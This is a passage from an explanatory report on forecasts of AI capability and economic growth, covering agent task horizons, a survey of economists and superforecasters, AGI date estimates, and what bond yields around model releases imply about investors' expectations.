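The agents are still improving quickly. They now complete 4-to-8-hour tasks more often than they completed tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they can handle at that modest success rate has more than doubled. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than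 METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The 80% measure matters more to an employer that wants to leave an AI unsupervised.

Results also vary widely within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single horizon hides this variation, which is presumably greater across the whole economy.

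Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included work of this kind, such as designing new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, most of the key ideas behind its recent models still came from people, though one researcher there who felt they were better than AI at choosing ideas doubted that this advantage would last.

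Many jobs differ from METR's tasks in other ways. A manager has to find out what the problem is, persuade colleagues and deal with the results months later. A nurse or an electrician has to work in person. AI could therefore reach a working-year horizon in software in 2028 and still leave much of the economy's work to people. Such systems would affect other work sooner if AI researchers used them to find better ways of learning from sparse or slow feedback. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect automated research to do this.

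## What forecasters say and what bond prices imply

People who agree on when AI will take over AI research can still expect very different growth afterwards. Karger and colleagues therefore asked about capability and growth separately in a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Bond prices also indicate what people expect. Someone who expected to be ten times richer in 2040 would have little reason to save today, so interest rates would have to rise to attract savings.

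### The survey's scenarios and forecasts

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took about eight hours on average, and respondents explained their answers in writing. They estimated how likely each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 was to be accurate.

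| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average odds | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

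An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues also reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay the use of an AI that already had these abilities.

The economists therefore gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress. Yet overall they forecast GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. This is consistent with their forecasts for the three scenarios, which also average about 2.5% when weighted by the odds.

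The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is high compared with other forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth at about 2% for the next few years. The two forecasts available for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists expect about a percentage point more growth in the 2040s than official forecasters do, although AI may not be the whole reason.

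| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists' forecasts imply that, with rapid AI progress, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. AI experts expect a bigger effect, but their median growth forecast is still less than a fifth of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Some of the experts, however, forecast growth well above 10%.

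### Why the forecasts are so modest

Slow adoption was the reason economists gave most often. In Karger and colleagues' summary of the written answers, economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of chips and power, and the years it takes to build data centres and robot factories. Some expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of AI's benefit. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

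The 20% of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 wrote mostly about scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh all these obstacles. A few questioned whether American GDP would still mean much, wondering whether it would include production in outer space or whether the United States would still exist.

In other answers about the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, even though AI in this scenario would have surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. They expected it to use 15% of American electricity in 2050, up from about 1% in 2024. The economy they pictured is far from Byrnes's, in which machine workers keep building more machine workers.

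Economists also expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline to AI. The whole decline would reduce annual GDP growth by about half a percentage point, which helps explain why economists forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% in the rapid scenario, despite labour productivity growth of 4.0%.

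The forecasts are easier to defend if AI transforms desk work and robots lag behind. In Jones's illustrative calculation, replacing all cognitive labour over twenty years adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, close to the extra point that economists forecast. Respondents who departed from the scenario as written most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But the rapid scenario included robots that could help in any home or factory. With such robots, far fewer tasks would remain to hold back growth, and 3.5% annual growth would require very slow adoption for two decades.

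### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and a larger share were European. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location, which had little effect on the forecasts. They can't adjust for interest in AI, which probably affects who will spend eight hours answering questions about it. This objection applies less to the superforecasters, since 38 of the 54 invited finished. Their forecasts were similar to the economists'.

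The survey's website displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn respondents' forecasts towards them. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they combined individual forecasts into a single distribution, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating it. The cap doesn't change the medians in the table, but the AI experts' 90th percentile reached it, and the combined distribution can't show how much weight respondents gave to explosive growth.

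The rapid scenario may also fall short of AGI, though it comes close, since it includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Respondents chose whichever scenario best matched the world overall, so "rapid" could cover both an AI just past the moderate scenario and one far beyond all human abilities. The survey is strong evidence that few economists expect very capable AI to produce explosive growth, but weaker evidence about what they would forecast if machines could do every task.

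### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

In 2025, before these results appeared, Cunningham argued that growth forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. He thought that differences over AI's present effects, how fast it will be adopted and how easily it can replace human services mattered less.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates ranging from Acemoglu's extra 0.07 percentage points a year to growth of about 18% in a model by Korinek and Suh and 30% in Epoch AI's *GATE*. Acemoglu assumes AI close to today's, while Korinek and Suh assume full automation within 20 years. Modellers' own forecasts can differ from their models' results. *GATE*'s lead author, Erdil, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

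Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim by asking people to forecast growth in the same scenario. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose two others also expect 2% growth without rapid progress and both give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. Their forecasts are 2.1% and 2.8%, so the gap is about as large, but they disagree only about the economic effects of rapid progress.

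To measure both kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each economist's forecasts, combined the distributions and divided the total variance into four parts.

| Source of variation in forecasts of growth for 2025–2029 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
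| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. The figures for 2045–2049 are nearly the same.

That ratio overstates the case against Cunningham, because it includes disagreement about growth that has nothing to do with AI. Two economists who agreed about AI but expected different levels of immigration would add to the 16.1%. The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts some disagreement about capability as disagreement about economics. This second problem is probably small, because moving an economist from the lower to the upper quartile of odds on slow progress would change the growth forecast by only about 0.3 points.

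The forecasts for the rapid scenario provide better evidence. The middle half of economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, although all the economists were supposed to be imagining the same AI. There is similar evidence from February 2026, when another expert panel gave higher odds to rapid progress than these respondents had but made almost the same economic forecasts.

Cunningham's claim therefore seems right about the published models but wrong about most of the economists in this survey. If new AI systems convinced these economists that rapid progress was certain, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about a percentage point. To expect explosive growth, they would also have to change their minds about adoption and bottlenecks.

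### Dates for AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which co-ran the economists' survey, also regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. It published their latest dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit on its website, and its dates here come from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI.

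| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus users | One system passes a demanding Turing test, has general robotic abilities and does well on tests of knowledge | October 2032 |
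| Metaculus users | An easier version that doesn't require robotics | August 2028 |

The experts' date of 2050 is a conditional forecast. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If half of that probability falls before 2050, their forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by then, and the chance passes 50% only after 2050.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2032 and 2050. The Metaculus question requires robots, which makes it harder in one respect than the institute's definition, yet its date is 18 years earlier. But a system could pass its tests and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace an accountant. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who find short timelines plausible may be more likely to take part.

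Small changes in wording can matter even more than the choice of forecasters. When AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median answer was 2116, about 70 years later than the 2047 median for "every task". An occupation is only a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers' dates are also unstable across surveys, as a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 for every task.

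Superforecasters and AI specialists have both tended to underestimate progress on AI tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

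This record is a good reason to move the panels' dates earlier, though it can't show by how much. It is a weaker reason to raise their growth forecasts, because AI has often improved faster on tests than at the work the tests represent, and the economists who expected rapid progress still forecast modest growth. The record also concerns events a few years away, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI or growth in 2050.

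### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence of AI timelines in interest rates. They argued in a forum post that long-term rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Because rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, they concluded that either such AI was far away or markets were badly wrong. They developed the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

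The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. Suppose people learn that they will be much richer in ten years. An extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is today, so they want to save less and borrow more. But the extra goods don't exist yet, so they can't all consume more now. The interest rate has to rise until people are willing to wait. Economists usually write this as

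r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

If expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the real interest rate rises by 8 percentage points when γ is 1 and by 16 points when γ is 2. The economists' growth forecast for rapid progress is only one point above their overall forecast, so it would raise the real interest rate by only one or two points. Bond prices can therefore help test predictions of explosive growth, but they are little help in distinguishing growth of 2.5% from growth of 3.5%.

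Fear of extinction would also raise rates. A lender who thinks there is a 1% chance each year that AI will kill everyone has less reason to save and would want about one extra percentage point of interest. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect AI to make people rich or that they expect it to kill everyone, while low rates would be evidence that they expect neither.

In December 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year above inflation over ten years and about 2.6% over thirty. With γ at 1 and impatience at 0.5%, the formula gives an interest rate of 2.5% above inflation when people expect 2% growth, so bond prices were not evidence that investors were confident of explosive growth.

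### How much a small chance would show

The formula assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. If investors think explosive growth is possible but unlikely, the effect on bonds is much smaller than averaging the growth rates would suggest.

A bond's price depends on the average value of its payment across all possible futures. If growth is explosive, the payment is worth almost nothing to people who are already enormously rich. That future contributes nothing to the price, but it doesn't reduce the value of the payment in the other futures. A 10% chance of explosive growth can therefore lower the price by at most 10%. Over thirty years, a price that is 10% lower means a yield only about 0.4 percentage points higher. (The yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond and keeps it until the end.)

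| Chance that the payment will be worth almost nothing | Largest rise in the 10-year yield | Largest rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8.2 points |

These are upper limits, starting from yields of 2% and 2.5% and assuming nothing else changes. They apply equally to a chance of extinction. The chance is for the whole life of the bond, so it should normally be higher over thirty years than over ten.

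Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth within ten years likely. They can't rule out that investors give it a 10% chance, because that would add only about a point to yields, and other things move yields by far more. For example, the ten-year real yield rose by roughly three points from about −1% in 2021, which is as much as a 25% chance of explosive growth could add. Most of this rise came before the release of ChatGPT, as central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation.

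### Other objections to the bond argument

The simple formula doesn't fit ordinary growth very well. Many economists prefer a γ of 2 or more, which would make the real interest rate at least 4% when growth is 2%, well above what bonds paid. Historical evidence is also mixed on whether fast growth raises rates. Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected more growth, but Andrews and Farboodi report that several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship.

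Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. People who expect only more of what they already buy have less reason to save. But if people expect AI to produce new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, they may save to afford them. An extra dollar would then lose less of its usefulness to people as they got richer, so interest rates would rise less.

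Uncertainty also encourages saving. A programmer who thinks AI may either double her income or take her job has good reason to save in case she loses it. If most households expected the gains to go to owners of AI companies, they could save more even while expecting total output to soar. The formula leaves out this reason to save because it treats all consumers as one person who receives a share of everything.

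Someone who disagrees with the market could in theory profit by borrowing at today's low rates or by betting that bond prices will fall. But the bet might take many years to pay off, and the investor could run out of money first. The winnings would also be worth little to someone about to become rich anyway, and nothing to someone about to die. People who expect transformative AI soon may therefore not bet, and bond prices would then mostly reflect everyone else's opinion.

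### What happens to yields when companies release new models

Changes in yields may be more informative than their level, because many of the other influences on yields stay the same over a few weeks. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. The formula predicts that long-term yields will rise if investors take a release as a sign of faster growth. Yields instead fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

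Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders had access to models before the public did, so news may have leaked, but the early fall could also have an unrelated cause. To see whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number of dates in each year. They then corrected for testing many bonds.

| Test | 15 trading days either side of the release | 30 trading days either side |
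|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| The 22 releases up to 7 July 2025, whole series of yields shifted in time | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 releases with good news about AI progress, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Releases with good news up to 7 July 2025, series shifted in time | 3.0% | 12.0% |

Each percentage is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields and the assumptions of the test were correct. Shifting the series in time allows for the possibility that one company's release hastens another's. But this test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out later releases. Only one of the four results in the first two rows is significant at the usual 5% level.

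The last two rows cover releases around which Metaculus users moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. Yields fell most around the 17 releases of this kind and did not change significantly around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases without using bond prices, which makes coincidence less likely. The fall also remained when they controlled for other economic news and market volatility. But more than half of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Dropping some combinations of two or three dates also makes the result statistically insignificant.

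### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth. It could instead correspond to a fall of about 0.1 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy with no scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi proposed these explanations in the first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025).

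Taken literally, 30 such releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe. Yields also did not fall over the period as a whole, so they must have risen between releases. A lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the only explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity equally, and Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of ordinary bonds rose more.

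The 2026 version discusses three explanations in which yields can fall while investors expect more growth:

- AI could shift wealth to shareholders, so that the households whose saving determines bond prices expect to consume less.
- The gains could go to rich people who save much of their income and want somewhere safe to put it.
- Faster growth could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

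Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author defend the third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. This explanation fits the direction of the change, but other results from Andrews and Farboodi make it less convincing. The cost of insuring against an American government default showed no strong pattern around releases. Corporate bond yields also fell after good news about AI. If only government bonds had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields would probably have widened, but it did not.

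None of these explanations accounts for yields falling on good news about AI but not rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were not bad news. Around the time of those releases, Metaculus users predicted a later date for AGI under one definition, but on average they became more confident that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that bond yields fell around the release of models that companies kept on their own computers, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that open models spread the gains more widely, so more households expect to benefit. If so, yields depend on both how much income investors expect AI to produce and who they expect to receive it.

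The study therefore gives some evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it can't show whether they expect faster growth. Stock prices don't make this clear either. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500 index or in the share price of the chip company Nvidia after AI releases. They also cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, who infer growth expectations from how much technology companies are spending on AI. In their model, spending on this scale implies that someone expects high GDP growth, though with a great deal of uncertainty.
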